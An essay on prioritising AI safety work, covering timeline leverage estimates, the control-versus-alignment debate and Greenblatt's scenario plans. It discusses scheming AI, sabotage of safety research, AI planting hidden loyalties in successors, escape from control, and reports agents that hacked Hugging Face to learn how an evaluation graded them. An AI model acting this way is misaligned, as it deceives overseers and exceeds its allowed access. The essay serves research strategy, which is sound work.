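Saving the world is worth more if the world goes on to do well. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, pointed out that a world's need for rescue can be evidence about what that world is like. Asteroids strike peaceful and violent civilisations alike, so deflecting one saves an average world. Preventing a nuclear war disproportionately saves worlds where people are prone to start wars, and those worlds may have worse futures.

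An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that human nature is peaceful, with a future worth 1, and a one-third chance that it is violent, with a future worth 0.4. Deflecting an asteroid then saves a future worth 0.8 on average. Now suppose nuclear war has a 1% chance in the peaceful world and a 10% chance in the violent one. Five sixths of the total risk of nuclear war then comes from the violent world, so preventing a war saves a future worth only 0.5 on average.

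Readers of Trammell's essay objected that many catastrophes would be accidents, which reveal little about human nature. They added that a war that nearly happened may reflect circumstances people can change, in which case it is weak evidence about the distant future. One reader often used this kind of reasoning to set priorities but wasn't sure it had ever led to a useful conclusion.

The same reader applied it to AI. Alignment research matters most where the problem is neither too easy nor too hard, and in those worlds some developers would build misaligned AI unless they got outside help. A developer who needed help once will probably need it again. The reader concluded that alignment research is more valuable when others also promote caution among developers and build coalitions of careful research teams.

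In the scenario where interpretability pays off, a scan catches a scheming model that every other test missed. But a competitor may be about to release another scheming model undetected, so catching the first is worth much more if governance work has given someone the power to stop that release.

### Forethought's estimate for three dates

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) quantifies both the risk and the value of the world saved. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Mia and Will, who wrote the paper, compare three dates by which AI might be able to do all AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They consider only leverage, leaving aside how likely each date is.

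In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds such AI first, mostly through better software, and there are no binding international agreements on it. In 2035 the leader is probably still American but may be a different company, and China has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045 the two countries are about equally likely to lead, takeoff is probably slower, and people may have more time to use human-level AI for safety work.

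The estimate treats the expected value of the future as P × V, where P is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and V is the value of the future if people avoid it. A footnote in the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, sets the value of the future after a takeover at 0 and the best achievable future at 1. Work that reduces the chance of takeover is worth V times the increase in P, and work that improves the future if takeover is avoided is worth P times the increase in V. If P were 0.7 and V were 0.2, raising P by 0.01 would be worth 0.002, and raising V by 0.01 would be worth 0.007.

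Mia and Will assume that V depends almost entirely on the chance of reaching a near-best future. They each estimate that chance by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on people having avoided takeover and cleared the hurdles listed above it in the table.

| Probability of | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
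| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Empowering good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or aggregation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| V as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| V from multiplying the factors | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. The other catastrophes are mainly war and engineered pandemics. Values are good enough if the people who hold them would arrive at near-best values after careful reflection. That reflection could fail if people fix their values too early or if AI-driven propaganda corrupts them. Aggregation fails if groups with different values can't strike good bargains. A fifth probability is the chance of a near-best future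 if all this goes well. The authors set it to 1 for every date because they had no strong view on how it varies.

Mia's estimates show why the risk from concentrated power can be lowest at the middle date. Mia gives China a 10% chance of a decisive lead over its rivals in the 2027 scenario and a 50% chance in the 2045 one, and thinks such a lead would end in extreme concentration of power about half the time. For the United States, the chance of a decisive lead falls from 85% to 35%, and the risk that such a lead ends in a coup falls from 22% to 7%. The total risk for 2027 is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, mostly from the United States. For 2045 it is 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.07, or about 27% (the table implies 25%), and China accounts for nearly all of it. In 2035 the American risk has fallen sharply and the Chinese risk is still growing, so the total is about 20%.

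By Mia's figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 (0.27 versus 0.21). Someone who could remove 1 percentage point of takeover risk in the 2035 scenario would need to remove more than 1.29 points in the 2027 scenario to have higher leverage there. By Will's figures (0.068 versus 0.044), they would need to remove more than 1.54 points.

Forethought's published 2045 figure for Mia is wrong. Her four factors multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, which lowers the ratio of 2035 to 2045 from 1.93 to about 1.75. Will's factors multiply to 0.042, not 0.043, which raises his ratio from 1.58 to 1.62. The order of the dates stays the same for preventing takeover, but the case against 2045 is weaker on Mia's numbers than Forethought reported.

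Mia and Will reach similar totals for different reasons. Most of Mia's drop between 2035 and 2045 comes from failures of reflection, while most of Will's comes from worse values among the people in power. Forethought names concentration of power as the main drawback of short timelines, yet in that row 2035 is only 5% better than 2027 for Mia and 8% better for Will. The two rows below catastrophes, values and reflection, make 2035 25% better for Mia and 47% better for Will. Some of that difference still reflects concentration of power, because both count milder forms, such as rule by 100 people, under values. These two rows also contain the least certain numbers in the table. Mia calls several of them illegible guesses, and Will feels particularly unsure about reflection.

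Both authors say they could easily have ranked 2027 first on another day or with a slightly different model. They had expected longer timelines to look better, because short ones seem so chaotic, and changed their minds mainly because of China's growing influence. They consider their figures less important than the general point that the value of the future belongs in the calculation.

The comparison also depends on how much risk anyone could remove at each date, which the thresholds don't measure. Forethought's answer differs for people and money. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well clear the threshold for 2027, because few others would have time to help. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by then, so 2035 looks better for them. Forethought also expects resources to grow, based on the record of the effective altruism community,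 a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. That community has grown by roughly 10% to 25% a year. At that pace, its resources would double between 2027 and 2035 at the low end and grow sixfold at the high end. But governments and other philanthropists would also have had longer to act, which leaves less for each extra person to do.

For work that improves the future, Forethought tentatively favours 2045. It expects P to be higher on longer timelines, because takeoff will probably be slower and more people will have worked on the problem. But today's models learn a great deal about human values from human writing, and a later kind of AI might not. The safety field may also have lost its present influence over the leading developers by then, especially if governments take over or China moves ahead.

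This doesn't change the result of a reverse check within a single date, because V multiplies the value of all work against takeover equally. It does matter for agendas that help at several dates, and for governance, which can raise both P and V. For example, a deal that prevents a race could also prevent one country or company from seizing control.

### Other weights for the same dates

A 2026 essay, *Timelines to what?*, gives more weight to short timelines. It argues that the date AI reaches some level of ability matters less than the dates when people make the most important decisions about it. Greenblatt roughly estimates that 15% of the importance of these decisions falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The essay multiplies the first share by 3 and the last by 1/3 to allow for leverage, then rescales all four to add up to 100%. This puts 44% of the weight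 before 2029 and 13% after 2036.

The argument depends mostly on the multipliers, which the author admits may be totally wrong. They come from a funder's 2024 internal survey, which asked a slightly different question. Replacing them with 1.5 and 2/3 lowers the weight on the years before 2029 to 24%, less than the weight on the years after 2036.

The multipliers reflect neglectedness and how well people can target their work, but not the value of the future. Forethought's estimate can be used to add that value if its three dates stand for the years before 2029, from 2029 to 2036, and after 2036. The weight on the years before 2029 then falls from 44% to about 40% with Mia's factors, and to about 35% with Will's. Both figures are still higher than the weight on any other period in the essay, so the two estimates conflict less than their titles suggest. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty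 is about how much more a person can achieve early on.

Some decisions don't need a precise answer. The essay considers a two-year policy degree that starts in January 2027 and would make someone 40% more effective until 2036. Without the adjustment for leverage, the student would miss years that hold 15% of the importance and be 40% more effective in years that hold 45%, a gain of 18%, so the degree is narrowly worthwhile. It is no longer worthwhile if work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. The same calculation applies to a researcher who would need two years to retrain for another agenda.

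People with identical timelines can also favor different work if their success curves differ. Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that someone who thinks doom is very likely might focus on long timelines, expecting the surviving worlds to be found there. Someone who thinks doom is unlikely should worry most about unusually short timelines, where most of the danger lies. Suppose an optimist puts survival at 60% if AI comes early and 95% if it comes late. By the p(1 − p) rule, work aimed at the early date does about five times as much good. If a pessimist puts the same chances at 2% and 20%, work aimed at the late date does about eight times as much good.

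Delaney also lists practical considerations. If AI comes soon, the companies, techniques and governments involved are easier to predict. People who plan for an early date can also change course if it passes, while plans for a late date may be worthless if AI arrives first. In favor of planning for longer timelines, many people in the field are young and will have more influence later, and some work has to happen in sequence, such as negotiating certain international agreements. Such work needs an early start, which counts against one reader's conclusion that people should do the short-timeline work now and leave the rest for later.

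Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, and suspects that people in the field may already be betting on an early date instead of just insuring against it. Amodei's case for interpretability relies on export controls to keep democracies ahead while researchers finish the tools, but Ord thinks that by 2035 the controls may have backfired by pushing China to build its own chip industry. Longer timelines would give interpretability more time to mature but make the democracies' lead less secure. How longer timelines would affect the techniques is also unclear, since the architecture behind today's language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote.

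Forethought published its estimate almost two years before the end of 2027. About one year now remains, so anyone choosing an agenda for that scenario has to ask what they could finish in that time.

### Research that AI could finish

Some agendas have no chance of being finished that soon. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post from April 2025, argues that they can still be worth pursuing because AI systems could take over the research, provided people first develop the ideas far enough to give it a clear direction. Otherwise people would depend more heavily on the AI's own judgement about which lines of alignment research to follow. The post applies this argument mainly to decision theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed systems are and how they reason. It expects interpretability and control to have more immediate uses.

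The plan works only if somebody assigns AI researchers to the agenda. One reader concluded that its supporters should focus on making it credible to the heads of AI companies, who would control those researchers. Another replied that outsiders could use the public models, since several companies compete to sell access and none stays ahead for long. Others doubted that this would last. Companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research, or stop selling models that had become dangerous. And if progress speeds up, a model only 90 days behind the best one could be far less capable.

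One reader raised a sharper objection about opportunity cost. A half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but the time spent on it could have gone to monitoring existing models or to governance. The reader guessed that short timelines make long-term research a tenth as useful. They also feared that flawed foundations would send AI researchers in the wrong direction, and suspected that people already committed to theory would find the argument too comforting.

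Even if the factor of ten is only a guess, it illustrates a gap in the handover argument. An agenda can keep some value on short timelines and still be worth less there than a rival. Suppose an agenda would be worth 20 with decades to mature and 2 as a starting point for AI, while a rival is worth 5 on either timeline. The rival is the better choice on short timelines, so the agenda is the better bet overall only if long timelines are likely enough to make up the difference, which here means a chance of more than one in six.

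The prospect of handing research over to AI also changes what people should do within an agenda. They can put off work that needs a lot of engineering and prepare to supervise AIs that do research. One reader thought the most urgent tasks were finding out whether an approach could work at all and developing ways to verify the results. Another objected that the AI doing the research might be misaligned, in which case a clear research plan would not make its output trustworthy. Both points are reasons to prioritise scalable oversight and control rather than further progress on the theory, at least until people can hand the theory to an AI whose work they can check.

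## Estimates that set control against alignment

Many people who could work on control could also work on alignment, and a few of them have roughly estimated how the field should divide its effort. Mark Xu (2024), in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, argued that people should move between the two until one more unit of work in either would reduce risk by the same amount. He guessed that the right split among his readers was close to half and half, so an alignment researcher reading the post had about a 45% chance of doing more good in control. A 2026 estimate of the best split is eight units of alignment work to one of control. The best-known argument against control was published between these two estimates.

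### Slop or scheming

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth (2025) argues that control addresses only a small part of the risk. He says control researchers care only about deliberate scheming by early transformative AI, which is roughly as capable as people and can greatly speed up research. He thinks most of the danger comes later, from superintelligence. He expects it to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody first solves technical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

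Supporters of control hope that early AI will help solve those problems. In the catastrophe Wentworth considers typical, the AI produces slop instead. The developer's alignment team, which has only worked on aligning present systems, mistakes the slop for a solution, and the developer then lets the AI improve itself.

In some of the variants Wentworth lists, managers might consult the alignment team only for appearances, or the AI might flatter the researchers with clever arguments for their favourite ideas. He thinks adding intermediate generations of AI doesn't help, because people must then get each generation to solve the alignment problems of the next. He finds it plausible that early AI has a 2% to 20% chance of scheming successfully. Many researchers put the total risk in that range, and he thinks they have left out most of the risk.

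In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

A commenter on Wentworth's post expected an AI that could solve old puzzles in physics to produce more than slop in alignment. Wentworth expects such an AI to solve the puzzles and still produce slop in alignment, because training rewards correct answers where people can check the work but may reward answers that appeal to their biases where they can't. Another commenter complained that several items on his list are failures of leadership, which no technical agenda could prevent. Wentworth replied that leaders find it much easier to act well in a field that people understand, such as electrical engineering.

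Shlegeris called the post a reasonable account of control's limits but a very unconvincing argument for giving control less than, say, 20% of all safety research. He thought that preventing a scheming early AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research seemed "quite robustly good", and that sceptics bore some of the burden of proof. He hadn't justified a figure in detail, partly because that would require forecasts such as whether escaped AIs would push developers into building a superintelligence they couldn't control. He also counted getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, although Redwood had mostly studied the simpler problem of preventing catastrophes.

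About eight months later, Wentworth commented that he and Shlegeris had identified the crux of their disagreement but never debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth thought Shlegeris hadn't answered the core of his critique, and admitted that he hadn't argued strongly against Shlegeris's crux either.

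The comments contain the start of that argument. A defender of control thought it was crazy to suppose that huge numbers of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann could scheme without it mattering. Wentworth answered that the critical AIs might arrive before there were huge numbers of AIs that clever, that simple precautions might still be enough, or that scheming might not arise by default. He also argued that if slop and scheming both stayed at their current levels, slop would be by far the bigger obstacle to using AI for alignment research.

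That was in early 2025. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Given that goal, the episode is weak evidence about AI that schemes for power. It is better evidence that early AI can cause trouble outside the limits its developers set, and Shlegeris had pointed out that control also covers some threats that involve no scheming. Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan say the safety community has largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment.

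### A model with two stages

Another commenter liked Wentworth's simplified picture, in which humanity has to survive early AI and then superintelligence, but added invented numbers and reached the opposite conclusion. The commenter set the first risk at 10% and the second at 99%, and supposed that a billion dollars could either halve the first or cut the second to 98%.

| Extra spending | Chance of surviving early AI | Chance of surviving superintelligence | Chance of surviving both |
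|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| $1 billion on control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.80% |

The commenter concluded that control and alignment are both worth billions of dollars, since even the 0.05 percentage points that control adds is a large gain when the whole human future is at stake. But the alignment money adds 0.90 points, 18 times as much. On these estimates, a funder with one billion dollars should put all of it into alignment, which supports Wentworth's position on where the next dollar should go.

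The commenter assumed that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of passing whichever stage it goes to. Doubling odds of 9 to 1 gives 18 to 1, a risk of about 5%, and doubling odds of 1 to 99 gives 2 to 99, a risk of about 98%. The same assumption works for any pair of risks. Let p1 and p2 be the chances of passing the two stages, so that the chance of surviving both is p1 × p2. Doubling the odds of passing stage i raises pi to 2pi/(1 + pi), which adds

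p1 × p2 × (1 − pi)/(1 + pi)

to the chance of surviving both. The product p1 × p2 is the same whichever stage gets the money, and the fraction is larger when pi is smaller. At equal cost, then, the riskier stage always wins.

With the risk from early AI fixed at 10%, the formula gives these results:

| Risk from superintelligence | Gain from control (points) | Gain from alignment (points) | Better choice |
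|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.88 | Alignment, by a factor of 19 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 15.0 | Alignment, by a factor of 6 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 8.0 | Alignment, by a factor of 2 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 4.3 | Equal |
| 5% | 4.5 | 2.2 | Control, by a factor of 2 |

The answer reverses once the later risk falls below 10%. Control also becomes far more valuable in absolute terms as the later stage gets safer, because surviving early AI is worth little if people are almost certain to die from later AI. Someone as pessimistic about superintelligence as Wentworth therefore has less reason to work on control than someone who thinks later AI will probably turn out fine.

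If every further billion doubled the odds again, the first ten would all go to alignment. The later risk would then be down to about 9%, and the eleventh billion would go to control. Returns are unlikely to stay that high. If returns, measured in log-odds, are instead logarithmic, the gain from a small amount of extra work on a stage is proportional to its remaining risk divided by the effort already spent on it. The best split makes these gains equal, so effort is divided in proportion to the remaining risks. With remaining risks of 99% and 10%, that means about ten units of alignment work to one of control, and with risks of 40% and 10%, four to one. Shlegeris's 20% would match the four-to-one split if all other safety research counted as alignment.

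### Unequal costs and better research

The commenter assumed that the two fields were similarly neglected and similarly tractable. Xu thinks control is much more tractable. Organisations have long protected secrets from their own staff, and control researchers can test their measures in plausible scenarios without first settling what deception is or how likely it is. He also expects that control work will be easier to hand over to AI when time is short, and that a good control scheme will be easier to defend to security professionals.

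By the commenter's figures, control is the better choice only if doubling the odds of surviving early AI takes less than about a nineteenth of the resources needed to double the odds of surviving superintelligence. If the later risk is 50%, the threshold is about a sixth. Differences of that size are quite possible. If, as Wentworth says, nobody has any idea how to align a superintelligence, the later risk is high, but reducing it may also take a very large amount of resources.

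The model also treats the two stages as independent, although early AI may do much of the research that determines whether humanity survives the second stage. One reply to Wentworth argued that slop is probably much harder to fix if the AIs producing it are also scheming. If so, control raises p2 as well as p1. To match the effect of the alignment spending in the commenter's example, a billion dollars spent on control would have to raise p2 from 1% to about 1.9%, in addition to halving the first risk. Nearly all of control's value would then come from better alignment research rather than from preventing early disasters.

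Control could also lower p2. A commenter worried that preventing minor disasters would also prevent the alarm that might make people more careful. In the example, a fall in p2 from 1% to 0.95% would cancel the whole gain from control. The reply was that the same worry applies to alignment research, and that control might catch an AI trying to do something bad, which would also raise the alarm. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, reports that critics now make much the same criticisms of everyday alignment work on current models. They argue that its techniques probably won't scale to superintelligence, that it helps developers move faster, and that it makes a warning less likely. These criticisms may be right, but because they apply to both agendas, they give little reason to prefer one over the other.

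Wei Dai, replying to Xu, doubted that a controlled AI would contribute much to alignment. Parts of the problem are philosophically confusing, and solutions to them are hard to verify, so people would have trouble trusting the AI's work. He expected developers to use such AIs mainly to control more powerful ones, in an increasingly fragile arrangement. He thought control would also make AI more commercially useful and so speed up the AI race.

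Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, was very sceptical that further control research would speed up AI much. He also thought that a lot of useful alignment work doesn't depend on resolving philosophical confusion. His target is an AI that outperforms top human experts and that people can trust to decide how to handle later systems. He suggested that huge amounts of AI labour, spent on fairly ordinary experiments, might cut the risk of missing that target by a factor of four. Control could also give people more time by making it easier for developers to stall, and arguing for a pause might become radically easier once very powerful AI existed and people could study it.

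Greenblatt's target changes the second stage to building a trustworthy successor of moderate ability. That should be much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, so the risk at that step could be far below 99%, which would shift the comparison towards control. Wentworth's point about generations still applies, because the successor must then reach superintelligence safely. Habryka, another critic, thought the difficult and important part was working out how to use controlled AI to achieve a global moratorium or to make progress on the hardest alignment problems. He had seen little work on either. Until somebody does that work, an estimate that credits control with a large rise in p2 is optimistic.

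One commenter suggested that control might be five to ten times less important than dealing with slop and still be indispensable. This is possible in the two-stage model, because a zero chance of passing either stage means a zero chance of surviving both. But an indispensable agenda may already have enough people working on it, so this doesn't settle which agenda the next person should join.

### Control in its own payoff scenario

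The 10% risk from early AI is an average over futures in which early AI schemes and futures in which it doesn't. Control's payoff scenario includes only the futures with scheming, where the risk is higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early AI has a 25% chance of scheming and, if it schemes, a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is still 10%, but the risk in the payoff scenario is 40%.

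If control and work on later AI take equal resources, control still fails the reverse check when the later risk is above 40%, but by a much smaller margin than before. Alignment wins by a factor of about 4 instead of 19 when the later risk is 99%, and by a factor of only 1.3 when it is 50%. If Xu is even roughly right about tractability, control could pass the check. It would lose that advantage if a controlled schemer mostly produced slop, because people would survive the first stage without getting any closer to surviving the second.

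Control also competes with alignment work on early AI. A check that starts by assuming a scheming AI leaves out this work, along with governance work that would change the scenario. In the invented example, halving the chance that early AI schemes lowers the overall first-stage risk from 10% to 5%, as much as halving a schemer's chance of success. Preventing scheming would also remove one reason to distrust the AI's research, although that research could still be slop.

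### The case for eight to one

Alec Harris compared control with this nearer kind of alignment in the 2026 post that proposed eight to one. Harris counts an AI as aligned if it is aligned well enough not to take over, even if the method used to align it wouldn't work on a superintelligence. Harris's *Power-seeking agents will likely be developed* argued that training AI on long tasks will push it towards seeking power, so the proposal doesn't come from confidence that AI will be harmless by default.

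The post's main idea is a "control window", the range of ability in which an AI could take over without control research but not with it. Suppose that without control research, an AI needs 200 points of intelligence, on an invented scale, to take over. If the easiest and most effective measures raise that to 225, the next control researcher has to find ways to restrain an even more capable AI. Harris expects the window to be narrow and to close fairly early, leaving little time for useful alignment research.

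Alignment has a similar window, which Harris expects to be wider and to last until AI is more capable. Alignment researchers have to manage training methods and data, and Harris thinks the difficulty of doing so grows more slowly than the difficulty of managing an intelligent opponent. Harris also objects that people often ask whether an alignment method would work on a superintelligence, but only ask whether control would get useful work out of the next few generations of AI. Alignment work can also succeed by making the next generation safe enough to help with the one after it.

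The ratio comes from a few rough judgements. Harris counts about four people in alignment for every one in control. This would give the next person in control a fourfold advantage from neglectedness, but Harris expects control to run out of good ideas about twice as fast, which halves that advantage. Harris also judges control to be about a quarter as impactful as alignment before allowing for neglectedness. The next person therefore does about twice as much good in alignment, and would do equal good in either at a ratio of eight to one. Harris would like the extra alignment researchers to come from other fields, such as interpretability, rather than from control.

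The factor of four is a judgement that no measurement supports. Several readers thought it too high. One agreed that alignment should have more people than control but suggested only three or four times as many, because AI companies have commercial reasons to do this kind of alignment work anyway. Harris admitted that the estimate hadn't allowed for this. If company researchers did half of all the work and were split sixteen to one between alignment and control, outside researchers would need a split of only about five to one to bring the total to eight to one.

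Another reader leaned towards two or three to one. They argued that control is useful well before an AI could take over, because it also reduces the harm from imperfect alignment. For example, if a model cheats on 10% of the tasks that people find hard to supervise, control might bring that down to 2%. A third reader pointed out that an AI too weak to take over could still sabotage alignment research, and that stopping it could determine whether its more powerful successors are safe. Harris's window omits this benefit because it starts only when takeover becomes possible.

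Readers also disagreed with Harris about whether a scheming AI or the training process is harder to deal with. One would rather face the scheming AI, because training optimises directly for whatever imperfect measure of alignment the developer chooses. Another thought progress was easier to judge in control research than in alignment research. Harris replied that control experiments can mislead too, since a real schemer may behave very differently from the people or models that researchers use to imitate one. A defender of control answered that researchers will eventually be able to run the experiments on the actual systems they are worried about, so much of the present work can be preparation for that.

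The post also suggests that control could do harm. If developers treat AI systems as enemies and later systems learn this from their training data, those systems might take on that role. One reader replied that an AI so easily influenced would be too fragile to be very useful, and that telling AI systems honestly how much people distrust them would be a less drastic remedy than giving up control. Harris didn't find the argument strong enough to justify abandoning control either.

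If returns are logarithmic and the field is split about four to one between alignment and control, the next person does twice as much good in alignment as in control if Harris's estimate of eight to one is right, equal good in either if the best split is four to one, and twice as much good in control if it is two to one. Someone who is more than twice as good at one kind of work as at the other, compared with the average researcher, can therefore choose that kind whichever of these estimates is right.

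## Scenario plans: what work each level of political will calls for

An estimate like eight to one covers how much of each kind of work to do, but not when to do it. Work done in the wrong order can be useless. For example, a developer that wants to test whether its AI is fit to run safety research has to deal with scheming first, because a scheming AI would behave well during the tests. A scenario plan sets out one future step by step, so readers can check whether each piece of work will be ready in time for the steps that depend on it.

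AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls this kind of check scenario scrutiny. It means trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better, and seeing where the proposal runs into trouble. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, adds that a plan is more likely to have hidden difficulties or contradictions if nobody has gamed it out even once.

In *AI 2040*, for example, one alternative to the recommended deal, Plan S, freezes AI capabilities but lets chip factories keep growing slowly. A reader pointed out that the world would leave the freeze with far more computing power than it had at the start, which would make takeoff faster, and suggested banning research into more efficient chips as well. Few people would notice this problem in a one-line call for a pause. A detailed plan also gives critics specific claims to dispute. According to Astral Codex Ten's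 *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, so the plan also has to cover what somebody could do with the other 1.5%.

A scenario plan can't show how likely its scenario is. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project predicts what would follow from the deal, but doesn't predict that the deal will happen. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, Britain's Government Office for Science combined six uncertainties into five scenarios for testing policies, and it expects the real future to contain elements of each. Because these scenarios overlap, they don't fit the expected-value formula. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends comparing strategies across several futures because forecasts about AI are unreliable. That comparison can identify a strategy that does well in all of them, but choosing between strategies that each do well in only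 some futures still requires probabilities.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt sorted his plans by how much political will they need. His estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, with 13% under Plan B. Charbel Raphael criticised the framework and posted a table that gives a probability and a risk for each plan. The table below combines both sets of figures.

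| Plan | Who acts | Lead time for safety work | Probability | Takeover risk | Contribution to total risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, in close cooperation | About 10 years | 5% | 7% | 0.35 |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | 10% | 13% | 1.30 |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | 25% | 20% | 5.00 |
| D | A small team inside the company | Little or none | 45% | 45% | 20.25 |
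| E | Almost nobody | None | 15% | 75% | 11.25 |

The last column adds up to a 38% chance of takeover, and Plans C and D account for two thirds of it. Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly try to make those two plans go better, and stressed how much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

A scenario can carry a large share of the risk even if work on it achieves little. A rough correction, based on the success curve, is to weight each plan's probability by p(1 − p), where p is the chance of avoiding takeover. This raises the combined share of Plans C and D to 78% and cuts Plan E's from 29% to 14%. Even 14% probably overstates the value of technical work in Plan E, because nobody is likely to use the results. The useful work in that scenario is raising political will.

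The table also shows how much greater political will would reduce risk. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan C removes 0.25 points of risk, because the risk is 45% under D and 20% under C. Technical work would have to lower the risk within Plan D to about 44.4% to achieve the same reduction. Moving a point from E to D removes 0.30 points, while moving one from C to B removes only 0.07. If the two were equally hard, persuading a reckless company to tolerate a small safety team would therefore reduce risk about four times as much as persuading the government to help a company that is already careful.

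These sums are right only if the extra political will causes all of the difference in risk, and some of it may have other causes. Governments might act because AI has already done something alarming, in which case Plan A could come about mostly in worlds where the problem is unusually hard. Or companies might behave better when progress is slow, and slow progress lowers the risk anyway.

Charbel Raphael objects that Plan B depends on China. The American government would be trying to gain time without China's agreement, so it may not get the one to three years if Chinese companies are close behind. Greenblatt replied briefly that the United States could sabotage those companies. Charbel Raphael then asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to re-estimate the risk under Plan B, and the result was about 27%, with a 90% interval of 15% to 45%. This estimate is weak evidence, but adopting it would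 add only 1.4 points to the total risk and leave Plans C and D with 64% of it. The objection matters more if it also applies to Plan C, since a company that slows down alone can lose its lead to a Chinese rival too.

The table counts only takeover by AI. Charbel Raphael puts the chance of extreme concentration of power, or of people gradually losing control of their institutions, at around 40%, compared with about 10% for a direct takeover by scheming AI once measures like control are in place. Plans C and D look worse on that view, because even if they succeed, they leave one company with the most powerful AI. AI Futures Project shares the worry and expects that if a racing company aligned its AI, a tiny group of people would effectively command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months.

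### The roadmap for Plan C

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040* in July 2026 with supplements that include an alignment roadmap by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen. The main scenario describes Plan A, but they wrote the roadmap for Plan C and call it a very rough draft. They assume that a responsible company leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months. Its leaders will make major sacrifices to prevent a takeover, such as slowing down for several months, but they lean towards going ahead and will accept a large risk to win.

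Greenblatt and Larsen think that takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows their plan. That is hard to reconcile with a 20% risk under Plan C. If the true figure is closer to 50%, then either the risk under Plan D is much higher than 45% or using the lead for safety work reduces the risk very little. The AI Futures Project also doesn't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone. It has published a careful plan for a world it considers unlikely, in the hope that a company with limited resources would use them well.

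The plan has four phases. The first, preparation, has already begun and lasts until AI triples the output of AI research labour, or can do nearly all of the work a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. Until then, AI is too weak to be a major danger to humanity's survival or to speed up safety research very much.

In the next phase, mitigation and elicitation, AI is capable enough to do serious damage if it schemes. It is also very useful for safety research if people can get it to do its best work, which is what elicitation means. The company restricts its AIs, studies how scheming arises, and has as many of them work on the problem as it safely can.

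The company then pauses, meaning it stops making its AI more generally capable. By default, the pause starts once the AI is capable enough to take over AI development and safety research if people could trust it. Greenblatt and Larsen want the company to use most of its lead during this pause, because each month of delay produces more research when the AI doing the research is more capable. The pause ends with the handoff, when people let AI systems run further AI development and safety work, including the strategic decisions.

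After the handoff, the AIs still have to deal with the company's competitors. If the AIs have found a way to align superintelligence that takes few extra resources, they can give it away. If the method takes many, careless competitors won't use it, and the AIs must stay ahead of them, sabotage them, or get governments to stop them. So the company has to save part of its lead for after the handoff.

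Control measures must keep working until AI is capable enough for a handoff. Greenblatt and Larsen expect that they will, but aren't sure. If control fails earlier, the company must either pause with a weaker AI that does less research per month or continue with one it can't reliably restrain. Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some of the risk of continuing to save time for the end. Harris's narrow control window would make this problem worse, since a company might spend much of the plan beyond it.

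### Where the effort goes

The roadmap divides safety research into control, studies of misaligned models, making AI useful for safety work and fit for a handoff, other science, buying time, and measuring and demonstrating what AI can do. Security against human attackers is separate.

Among the threats that control research addresses, Greenblatt and Larsen worry most about an AI planting hidden loyalties in its successors, because whoever shapes the next model shapes every later one. Sabotage of safety research comes second, followed by political influence inside the company. Escape onto the internet ranks only fourth, since most of the computing power stays in the company's data centres. An AI that secretly ran unmonitored copies of itself there could do more harm than one that got out. By this ranking, the next control researcher should work on protecting the training of new models before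 containment.

Misaligned models give researchers something to test their remedies on. Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that half the value lies in models that come to scheme by themselves, even if researchers rigged the training to make this likely. Greenblatt assigns a third to looser analogies, such as a model that expresses conservative views only when it is confident that the user is conservative, and the remaining sixth to models that researchers train directly to act like schemers. Researchers can make this last kind without catching a real schemer, but what they learn from it may not transfer to one.

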